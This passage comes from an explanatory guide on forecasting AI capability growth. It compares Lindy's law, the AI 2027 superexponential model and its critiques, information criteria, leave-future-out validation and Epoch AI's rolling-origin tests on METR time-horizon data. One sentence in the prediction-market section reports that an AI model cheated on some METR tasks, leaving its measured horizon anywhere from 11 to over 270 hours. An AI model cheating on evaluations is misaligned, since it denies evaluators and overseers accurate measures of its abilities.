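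This counts against only one fitted ceiling, since a new logistic with a later inflection could fit all the newer results. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander collects cases in which forecasters repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would level off. UN demographers did this with falling birth rates, and energy forecasters did it with the growth of solar power. He also describes airspeed records, which did stop rising. They rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets, and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

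Alexander proposes Lindy's law for forecasting a process that the forecaster does not understand. Under this rule, a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. With the distribution he assumes, a trend that is a years old ends within the next s years with probability s / (a + s). He dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

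That result depends on what counts as one trend. If the relevant process is the training of reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024, the same formula gives a chance of about one half. Ge and colleagues take a position on this choice when they separate base ability from reasoning ability. The rule cannot settle the choice, but it shows how much a forecast of a plateau depends on a judgement made outside the series.

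### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known dispute about faster-than-exponential growth concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its accompanying forecasting model estimated when a company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons at 80% success and gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

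If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months. With d below 1, this sum never exceeds T / (1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at that time. Solving for the horizon h gives

h = h₀ · (1 − t/t*)^(−q), with t* = T / (1 − d) and q = ln 2 / ln(1/d)

Here h₀ is the starting horizon. For d = 0.9, q is about 6.6, which corresponds to a k of 1.15 in the growth equation, only slightly more feedback than the exponential has. The central settings were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

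| Months from the start | Fixed doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The table omits the part of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research. With that part included, even the version the project called exponential grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

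The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the modellers had set the 10% reduction by hand and given it no uncertainty, although few other parameters mattered as much. The formula for t* shows how much it matters. With a 4.5-month first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 30, 45 and 56 months for reductions of 15%, 10% and 8% respectively. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so even a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would give the same date.

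To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but one curve reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that same date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly found, in a Bayesian comparison, that four curves fit the newer data about equally well. The curve actually used in *AI 2027* was different from both of titotal's and, with its central settings, fitted the past worse than either. When run backwards, the *AI 2027* model also implied that AI research in 2022 went at only about 0.6 times the speed of research without AI help, which makes no sense because less useful AI tools would still not have slowed research down.

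In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project (2025) agreed that one can draw many different lines through the data. It traced the impossible research speeds to code that mistakenly interpolated the total speed, when the modellers had meant to interpolate only the extra speed that AI provides. Halfway between speeds of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave 3.1 instead of 1.9. Correcting this mistake alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own moved one modeller's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

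The project also conceded that one argument for the superexponential was wrong, that the others were underdeveloped, and that a widely shared chart did not come from the model. With the mistake corrected, the superexponential fitted past data much better and the exponential looked worse. The project called this partly luck, because it had not run the check before publication. An untuned curve's match with past data is some evidence for the curve, but these data are a single noisy trend that METR assembled from three sets of tasks.

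The project responded to the objection about the starting horizon by arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date. A lower starting horizon should therefore come with a longer first doubling. Suppose the first doubling from 15 minutes takes five months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting at one millisecond adds about 20 earlier doublings, the first of which would take 40 months. The horizon would then reach infinity in more than 33 years instead of about four. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the 10% still has no support from data.

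The project concluded that it should have given the superexponential more than 45%, for conceptual reasons. An AI system that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with finite computing power and algorithmic progress, growth must at some point outpace an exponential. The project also said that doubling a time horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years depends more on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, than doubling it from one minute to two does. It expected those skills to transfer between tasks, which would make the later doublings easier.

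These arguments concern the far end of the curve and do not establish the horizon at which the doubling time should start to shrink. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, expected it to shrink substantially somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months, well beyond the range of METR's data at the time. The argument from infinity also requires the horizon to be defined relative to human performance. METR uses an absolute success rate, so if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI system that outperforms people at every task length. A forecaster can reasonably keep the superexponential as a candidate, but the weight it gets depends on these premises, and the forecaster should report results for several values of d.

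### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

All the curves so far need a series whose values have started to change. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better guide to the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but fails for tasks it cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which lists none of the abilities that stood out in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. He thinks economists who saw AI as a prediction machine made a similar mistake by assuming that later systems would be better versions of the ones they knew.

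His historical examples are mostly judgements about which kinds of task AI would master, not curves fitted to scores, so they are stronger evidence against extending a trend to new kinds of work than against extending it in time. Epoch AI similarly warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks where a computer can't easily check the answer. The three measures on which it found acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy.

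A score of zero gives a forecaster little information. Suppose an AI system fails all 50 tasks of a new benchmark. A true success rate of 1% would produce this result 61% of the time, and a rate of 0.01% would produce it almost always. If the logit of the success rate then rises by 1.5 a year, the system reaches 50% success after about three years in the first case and six in the second. The forecaster would also have to guess the yearly rise of 1.5, because a series of zeros has no slope from which to estimate it.

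Erdil instead reasons from the resources the human brain needs. He estimates that AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match it, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations, and he estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He treats every factor of ten in between as equally likely to bring success. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil takes 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the reasoning, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

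No series can test the assumption of an even spread over factors of ten, so this 10% is no firmer than a hand-set ceiling or a hand-set 10% reduction in doubling time. But it does give a forecast where curve fitting gives none. For tasks at or near zero, the list of candidates should therefore include a forecasting model in which logistic growth starts at an unknown date. The forecaster has to take the probabilities for that date from arguments like Erdil's and can begin to estimate the growth rate only after the first successes.

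## Choosing by penalised fit and by Bayesian prediction

A forecaster needs a score to rank the candidate models. The sum of squared residuals is unsuitable because adding parameters never raises it. Information criteria therefore add a penalty for each estimated parameter. Bayesian scores instead measure how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit. With hundreds of observations, these scores often rank the same model first, but with a dozen they may not.

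### Three penalties for extra parameters

The most common criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), its corrected version for small samples (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the likelihood (the probability density of the observed data under the fitted model), n is the number of observations, and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance. Lower values are better. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals.

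*The Akaike information criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 2019) explains that the criteria have different aims. A fitted model matches its own data better than it will match new data from the same process. AIC estimates the fit to new data, and in large samples 2k is the right correction on average. In small samples 2k is too small, so AIC tends to favour models with too many parameters. AICc uses a larger correction, which is exact for linear regression with normal errors if the candidate contains the true process as a special case. BIC approximately ranks the candidates by their probability of being true, assuming they were equally probable beforehand. With enough data, BIC selects the true model if it is among the candidates, while AIC selects the best predictor even if every candidate is wrong. Nobody has good reason to think that AI progress exactly follows a simple curve, so AIC's aim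 suits forecasting better, and a short series calls for AICc.

Suppose a forecaster has 12 points and wants to know whether growth has changed pace. A straight line has three parameters: intercept, slope and error variance. A line with one bend has five, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. The bent line scores better only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by at least the following amounts.

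| Criterion | Penalty for straight line, 12 points | Penalty for bent line, 12 points | Required fall, 12 points | Required fall, 30 points | Required fall, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6 | 10 | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| BIC | 7.5 | 12.4 | 34% | 20% | 9% |
| AICc | 9 | 20 | 60% | 17% | 4% |

If the bend halves the sum of squared residuals in a series of 12 points, AIC and BIC favour the bent line and AICc favours the straight one. All three may still penalise the bend too little, because trying every possible date for it gives the bent line more chances to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does.

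In the first section's series of six readings, the true process was a straight line, but the quadratic's AIC is 1.4 points lower than the line's, and its BIC is also lower. The quartic passes through every reading, so its AIC is minus infinity. The line's AICc is 27 points lower than the quadratic's, and the AICc formula breaks down for the quartic because n − k − 1 is negative. Cavanaugh and Neath cite a common guide under which a candidate within 2 points of the lowest AIC has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points above it has considerably less, and one more than 10 points above it has essentially none. By that guide, a gap of 1.4 points would not have justified dropping the line in favour of the quadratic.

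None of these penalties accounts for forecasting many steps ahead. According to Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, choosing the model with the lowest AIC amounts, in large samples, to choosing the one with the smallest error one step ahead. When a straight line is fitted to 12 evenly spaced points, uncertainty about the line adds an average of 0.17 times the error variance to the forecast variance at the dates in the data. It adds 1.0 times the error variance six steps after the last point and 2.2 times twelve steps after.

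In *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, Hansen (2010) derived the right penalty for regressions that predict a value h steps ahead from present values. In the extreme case, where both the predictors and the errors are highly persistent, it is h times the usual penalty. With 12 points and a lead time of four steps, two extra parameters would then have to reduce the sum of squared residuals by 74% instead of 28% to be worth including. That multiplier does not apply to a trend line with independent errors, but the usual penalty is still too small there. Hansen recommends leaving out each observation and its neighbours less than h steps away, fitting the candidate model to the rest, and measuring how well it predicts that observation.

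### When scores are not comparable

−2 ln L depends on the unit of measurement. If a forecaster fits the same curve to 12 time horizons in hours instead of minutes, its AIC falls by 98 points. The same problem arises between a curve fitted to minutes and one fitted to log minutes, so the AIC of METR's line through log horizons cannot be compared with that of a sigmoid through raw minutes.

A correction makes such a comparison possible. R-bloggers' *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* explains that normal errors in the logarithm imply a log-normal distribution on the original scale, so the forecaster should compute the likelihood from that distribution. This adds 2 Σ ln yᵢ to the score of the model fitted to logarithms. For 12 horizons with a geometric mean of 60 minutes, the correction is again 98 points, far more than the differences in score that usually decide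 between models.

The candidates must also be fitted to the same observations. A curve fitted to METR's AI models since 2023 will have a different AIC from one fitted to the whole series since 2019, mainly because the likelihood covers fewer points. Differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one, causes a similar problem because it removes the first observation. Hyndsight therefore recommends using a separate statistical test to decide how many times to difference a series, and the AIC only for the remaining choices.

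Software can also create false gaps between scores. *AIC calculations* notes that some programs drop a constant that depends only on the sample size. For 12 points that constant is 34, so the forecaster should compute every candidate's score in the same way.

Finally, the 2k correction in the AIC formula assumes that the fit maximises the likelihood without a penalty. The original procedure in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) maximised a weighted log-likelihood minus a penalty on steep curves, so the formula does not apply to its result.

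### Predicting observations left out of the fit

Bayesian forecasters start with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameters before seeing the data, and update it with the data to get a posterior. They often compare candidates by the expected log predictive density, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time (ELPD-LOO). Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe the calculation, which in its exact form has four steps:

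1. Remove one observation, yᵢ, and fit the candidate to all the others.
2. Draw many sets of parameter values from the posterior and compute the probability density of yᵢ under each.
3. Average these densities and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat this for every observation and add up the logarithms.

In symbols, with y₋ᵢ for all the observations except yᵢ,

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Higher ELPD values are better. ELPD has no explicit penalty for parameters, because a candidate that overfits will predict the held-out observations badly. A gap of one ELPD point corresponds to about two points of AIC.

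Refitting a large model hundreds of times is slow, so Vehtari and colleagues fit it once and reweight the posterior draws. They give more weight to the draws under which yᵢ was improbable, which approximates fitting the model without yᵢ. The approximation fails if a few draws receive most of the weight, and they provide a diagnostic for this, with values above 0.7 indicating that the result is unreliable. A forecaster who fits simple curves to a dozen points can refit the model for each omitted point instead. Even exact refitting has a small bias, because each fit uses one observation fewer than the final model will. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) gives a correction for this bias that matters mainly for short series.

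A more serious problem for forecasting is that most of the left-out observations lie between others. In the six-reading series, when the third reading, 108, is removed, the line predicts 108.0 and the quadratic 107.1. Five steps after the last reading, the line predicts 140 and the quadratic 151. Leaving out each reading in turn gives a typical error of 1.5 for the line and 1.3 for the quadratic, so a forecaster using this test would choose the quadratic, even though its forecast five steps ahead is 11 points too high.

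Leave-future-out validation removes everything after a given date. The forecaster fits the first L observations, predicts the next M, then adds one observation to the fit and repeats:

ELPD-LFO = Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ), summed from i = L to i = N − M

Here N is the length of the series, and the subscript m stands for M. In the six-reading series, the forecaster can predict the fifth and sixth readings from the first four, and the sixth from the first five. The typical error is then 1.6 for the line and 2.9 for the quadratic, which reverses their ranking, though three errors are too few to settle the order.

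Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, compared the two methods on simulated series of 200 observations. Leaving out single observations made forecasts look better than they were for every process except a constant one, especially for series with a trend. On 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, leaving out single years gave an ELPD of −88.9, while predicting each year from earlier years only gave −93.5.

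Bürkner and colleagues required at least 20 years of data before the first forecast, and METR's series is too short for that. With 14 AI models, eight of them in the first fit and a lead time of three models, the series yields only four forecasts to score, and these overlap. They also note that the uncertainty of the resulting score is hard to quantify.

### Four ability curves through METR's tasks

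*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, applies ELPD-LOO to the time-horizon data. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a trend to those estimates. The post instead estimates abilities and the trend together in a single item response model, using individual task results for AI models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans need, with a random deviation for that task. Each AI model's ability follows a curve over release dates, with a random deviation for that AI model.

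The author fitted this model with four ability curves and kept everything else the same. Ability is on a log scale, so the linear curve means the time horizon grows exponentially. With that curve, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The table gives the mean date at which the 50% time horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals in brackets. The post associates the longer length with the AI Futures Project's threshold for an automated coder.

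| Ability curve | Parameters | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
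| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 or 0), were all close to 0.067. Always predicting 50% would give a score of 0.25.

The six-point gap is an uncertain estimate, even though it would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1 if converted directly into odds. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the usual standard error for such gaps is often too small, and that the estimates are unreliable when the candidates make nearly the same predictions or there is little data. Their theory is for linear regression, but the near-identical Brier scores suggest the same problem here.

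The score may also be a weak test of the curves. The usual form of ELPD-LOO for such a model leaves out one result at a time, such as GPT-5's on a particular task. GPT-5's results on the other tasks still determine its ability closely, whatever curve connects it to earlier AI models. A better test would leave out all results of the later AI models.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa commented that METR had data back to 2019 and that some of the four curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He expected the linear curve and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole period best. The author then refitted the curves to METR's old and new data combined, and the largest gap shrank to about 3 points. The older AI models added a visible kink that none of the four smooth curves could fit well. The refit therefore gave no stronger reason to choose among the four, and the author had not tried a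 line with a break.

Commenters also disagreed about the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI models succeed 80% of the time. The author estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because of this spread, the length at which AI models succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks is about a tenth of the length at which they have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The author thought METR's figures were close to the longer length and so overstated current ability. Kwa replied that METR's method comes closer to the shorter length, and a statistician who works with METR reported that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's.

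For long forecasts, this tenfold disagreement matters less than the choice of curve. With the linear curve, using the shorter definition delays the 125-year crossing by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Keeping the shorter definition but switching to the quadratic curve makes the crossing 44 months earlier.

All of these intervals are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exactly known. In late 2026, The Information reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, just below the linear curve's interval. METR had changed its tasks by then, so this is only weak evidence of acceleration.

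### How prior weights set the forecast

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability density of the data under that candidate, averaged over the candidate's prior for its parameters. If these averages are about equal across candidates, the data leave the prior weights almost unchanged. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior.

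If a forecaster considers only the linear and quadratic curves and puts 5% on the quadratic, the mean date for the 125-year crossing is May 2032, and the chance of a crossing before 2030 is about 3%. Putting 45% on the quadratic, the weight that *AI 2027* gave to superexponential growth, moves the mean to May 2031 and raises the chance to about a quarter. A forecaster who puts 30% on the saturating curve in effect assigns a 30% chance to the crossing never happening.

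Good arguments support giving superexponential curves a weight as low as 5%. Their extra parameter brings no clear gain on METR's data. A superexponential curve can also score well by fitting a single change in growth rate, but it then keeps accelerating even if the real trend is exponential again. A simple account of long tasks also favours the exponential. If a task is a chain of equally hard steps and any failure ruins it, doubling the time horizon requires halving the failure rate per step, whether the horizon is one minute or one year, so later doublings are no easier than earlier ones.

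The weak point of that account is that many failures do not ruin a task. People make mistakes every day on projects that last for years, but still finish because they notice and fix their mistakes. An AI system that learned to correct its mistakes well could complete much longer tasks even if it made just as many errors per step. This supports the AI Futures Project's expectation that general skills will make later doublings easier, but METR's task results do not show how good those skills must be or when AI systems will acquire them.

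The lack of a clear gain in fit isn't evidence against acceleration beyond the range of the data either. AI systems that speed up AI research could also shorten the doubling time, even if each doubling required the same amount of research. A forecaster who expects this should model the feedback separately, so that they can correct it using measurements of research speed. The linear and quadratic forecasts of when the horizon reaches one month are only ten months apart, so giving the quadratic a low weight does little harm. For a horizon of 125 years, the forecast depends mostly on that weight, and the choice of weight rests on arguments about skills and research feedback that cannot be tested with the fitted scores.

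### How long a trend will last

Choosing a prior for when a trend will end raises the same difficulty. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses geysers to illustrate Lindy's law, his rule for predicting under complete ignorance. If a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive just before the end of an enormous interval. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

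The formula follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age a ends within the next s years only if that fraction is above a / (a + s), which has probability s / (a + s). The mean remaining life is infinite because the probability of lasting another s years, a / (a + s), falls too slowly as s grows.

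The current trend was seven years old in early 2026. This rule therefore gives it a 73% chance of lasting until September 2028, when the linear curve reaches a horizon of one month, and a 52% chance of lasting until July 2032, when the curve reaches 125 years. A forecaster could use these figures to limit confidence in the linear curve without estimating a ceiling.

Alexander admits that the start date is a choice. Starting the trend with GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, lowers the estimated chance that it will end within two years from 22% to 18%. He also says he does not know what the distribution behind the formula would mean for AI. The assumption that the forecast is made at a random moment in the trend's life is also doubtful, because people make these forecasts once a trend has become famous, which may happen late in its life.

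Forecasters are also rarely completely ignorant, since they know something about planned data centres and the cost of computing power. Alexander prefers to use an understanding of the process where one is available, so he asks anyone who predicts an early plateau either to model its causes or to explain why Lindy's law should not be the default. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue for a decade.

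Lindy's law also does not predict what happens after the trend ends. Growth could stop, slow down or speed up, any of which would end an exponential trend. The forecaster must still judge how likely a change is to be a lasting slowdown before turning the 22% into a weight for the saturating curve.

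## Testing candidates on data held back

Several growth curves can remain plausible for the same short series after a forecaster measures how well they fit. A rolling-origin test compares them more directly by checking how well each curve forecasts part of the past. The origin is the date of the last reading used to fit the curve. The test works like leave-future-out validation, but it needs no Bayesian model and can use any measure of error.

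### The test on ten readings

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the candidates, the lead time, the measure of error and the smallest amount of data to fit.
2. Set the origin and remove every later reading.
3. Fit each candidate to the readings that remain.
4. Forecast the reading at the chosen lead time and subtract the forecast from the observed value.
5. Move the origin forward by one reading and repeat steps 2 to 4 until no observed value remains for comparison.
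6. Average each candidate's errors.

Suppose an index has quarterly readings of 100, 103, 104, 108, 109, 113, 118, 121, 127 and 131. The forecaster wants to forecast six months, or two readings, ahead, and the first fit uses the first five readings. The candidates are a straight line and a quadratic, and the persistence forecast is the minimum standard.

| Last reading used | Observed six months later | Persistence | Straight line | Quadratic |
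|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 118 | 109 | 114.0 | 113.0 |
| 6th | 121 | 113 | 117.4 | 118.9 |
| 7th | 127 | 118 | 122.0 | 126.7 |
| 8th | 131 | 121 | 125.9 | 130.6 |
| Root mean square error | | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Mean absolute scaled error | | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The root mean square error (RMSE) of m forecasts with errors e₁ to eₘ is

RMSE = √((e₁² + … + eₘ²) / m)

Root mean squared error has the same unit as the series, and squaring gives large misses more weight than small ones. The quadratic's first forecast was 5 points too low, and that one miss makes up 84% of its total squared error.

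The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average size of the errors by the average change from one reading to the next:

MASE = mean of |eⱼ| / mean of |yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁|

Here the denominator comes from the five readings in the first fit, which changed by 2.25 points a quarter on average. MASE has no unit, so a forecaster can average it over series as different as a benchmark score and a capability index. The quadratic's MASE of 0.9 means its average error six months ahead was slightly smaller than the average change over three months. If the readings in the first fit are all equal, as in an incident series that starts with a run of zeros, the denominator is zero and MASE is undefined.

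The quadratic does better by either measure, but the index does not follow a quadratic. Its true value rises by 2.25 points a quarter up to the fifth reading and by 4.5 points a quarter afterwards, and the readings have errors of up to 1.5 points. Two years after the last reading, the true value is 167.5. When both curves are fitted to all ten readings, the line gives 156 for that date and the quadratic gives 187. The quadratic is therefore better for forecasting six months ahead and worse for two years ahead.

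### Scoring a whole distribution

RMSE and MASE score single-number forecasts. Probability forecasts need a proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score is proper because it uses squared error. If an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. With absolute error, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1, so absolute error is not proper and rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty.

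The ranked probability score (RPS) applies the squared error to a quantity that can fall into several ranges:

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the forecast probability that the quantity lies below threshold k, and Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Because the score uses thresholds, a forecast that puts most of its probability just beside the right range scores better than one that puts it far away.

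Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* is a play-money prediction market on the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model released by the end of that month. The bettors' probabilities changed a lot in two months.

| Longest time horizon | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 16% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 28% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% | 36% |
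| 16 to 24 hours | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | 4% | 5% |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies figures from METR's data file, gives 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Scored against that figure, with the percentages rescaled to add up to 100%, the December forecast has an RPS of 1.41 and the February forecast 0.84. About half of the December score comes from the 16-hour threshold, because bettors had put about 85% on a horizon below it. An uninformed forecast that gave all six ranges the same probability would have scored 0.86, only slightly worse than the February forecast and much better than the December one.

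These scores depend on which measurement counts as the outcome. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR treated cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it treated cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. If 71 hours were the outcome, the two forecasts would score 2.33 and 1.74.

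Nguyen and Fithian also report that their revised time horizons did better on a set of proper scores under cross-validation. That is evidence about how to measure existing AI models, but a growth curve has to forecast models that do not exist yet, so it needs to be tested on later releases.

### Eight curves on four capability series

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 to see whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four series: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch built from results on individual questions, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML V2. The mathematics index draws on several benchmarks, including MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath. Epoch tested eight candidates on each series, measuring t in years from the first observation.

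| Curve | Equation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | A straight line, with one bend if BIC favours it | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | 3 |
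| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | 3 |

Epoch AI fitted each curve by least squares and moved the forecast origin forward one observation at a time. It computed the RMSE at five lead times, from the next point to 12 months, and had chosen six months as the main one in advance. Where the data consisted of releases, it averaged the errors in two ways. One average gave every release equal weight, and the other gave every day equal weight so that periods with many releases would not dominate.

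| Series | First fit ends | Acceleration? | Separate six-month windows by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Yes | 3 |
| METR time horizon (log) | January 2024 | Yes | 4 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Yes | 3 |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No | 2 |

The reasoning split forecast best across the three series that accelerated, but several other upward-bending curves also did well on each, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

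On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the held-back data best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual conditions may explain this, since AI models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at such conditions. An equally good explanation is that the benchmark has only a short record from before reasoning models, and the test cannot show which explanation is right.

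To check how stable each ranking was, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. For daily data, it dropped blocks of 10%. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best performers. In a series of 20 observations or fewer, a curve has to beat the winner only once to join the set. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

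It also cautions against reading too much into the word "reasoning". Around the same time, companies began using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, and the curves cannot show which of these changes mattered. A forecaster who does not know what caused the faster growth has little basis for judging how long it will last.

### Few independent errors and many candidates

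Such a test provides little evidence, as the last column of the table shows. Epoch AI had many forecasts to score, but most of their windows overlap. If companies set records in March and April, the six-month windows after those releases share five months, so a surprise in the summer produces an error in both. Each series has only two to four windows that don't overlap. Even with three independent windows, one or the other of two equally good candidates would win all three a quarter of the time.

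Errors from different windows can also have the same cause. In the worked example, the straight line was too low all four times because growth sped up after the fifth reading. Epoch AI's stability check can catch a ranking that depends on one release, but it would miss one that depends on an event such as the arrival of reasoning models, because dropping any single AI model leaves that event in the data.

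Picking the best of eight candidates makes the winner look better than it is. If all eight are equally good and each measured RMSE has an independent random error of 20%, the lowest will be about 28% below the true figure on average. Epoch AI's curves make similar forecasts, so their errors move together and the bias should be smaller. But the study also produced up to 30 rankings per series, from six combinations of data preparation and averaging at five lead times. Epoch AI chose the six-month lead time in advance, so it could not pick a flattering one afterwards.

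The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the first cutoffs for two of the series, so a forecaster at those cutoffs could not have fitted a line to them or known that the distinction would matter. Epoch AI put the split on its list in 2026, when the jump was already visible. The split's success is good evidence that it describes what happened, but weaker evidence that a forecaster should have expected it to forecast well. The piecewise line is a fairer candidate in this respect because its bend is estimated only from data before each cutoff.

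The series itself can contain later information. Epoch AI says it fits its two question-based indexes to the full set of results, so AI models from 2026 affect the estimated difficulty of questions, which in turn affects the scores of AI models from 2024. A strict test would re-estimate the index at every forecast origin, using only the results available by then.

A short test is more useful for removing bad candidates than for ranking good ones. In the worked example, persistence had more than three times the quadratic's RMSE and did worse than both curves at every origin. A forecaster can drop persistence with some confidence, but which of the two curves does better depends on the lead time.

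### Six methods for benchmark scores

Companies and regulators often want to know when AI systems will reach a given score on a benchmark. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of forecasting this before using any of them to predict future scores. Two methods fit a logistic curve directly from the release date, or from the computing power used in training, to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from the date or computing power to a measure of general ability, then a logistic curve from that measure to the score.

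Pimpale and colleagues used two measures of general ability, Elo ratings and PC-1. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI models' answers. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AI models.

They sorted 38 AI models with scores on six benchmarks by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and forecast the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and forecast the fourth. They counted only the errors for the best AI models at each stage. They also recalculated PC-1 from the data available at each cutoff and left out the benchmark they were forecasting, which prevents the leak that affects Epoch AI's indexes.

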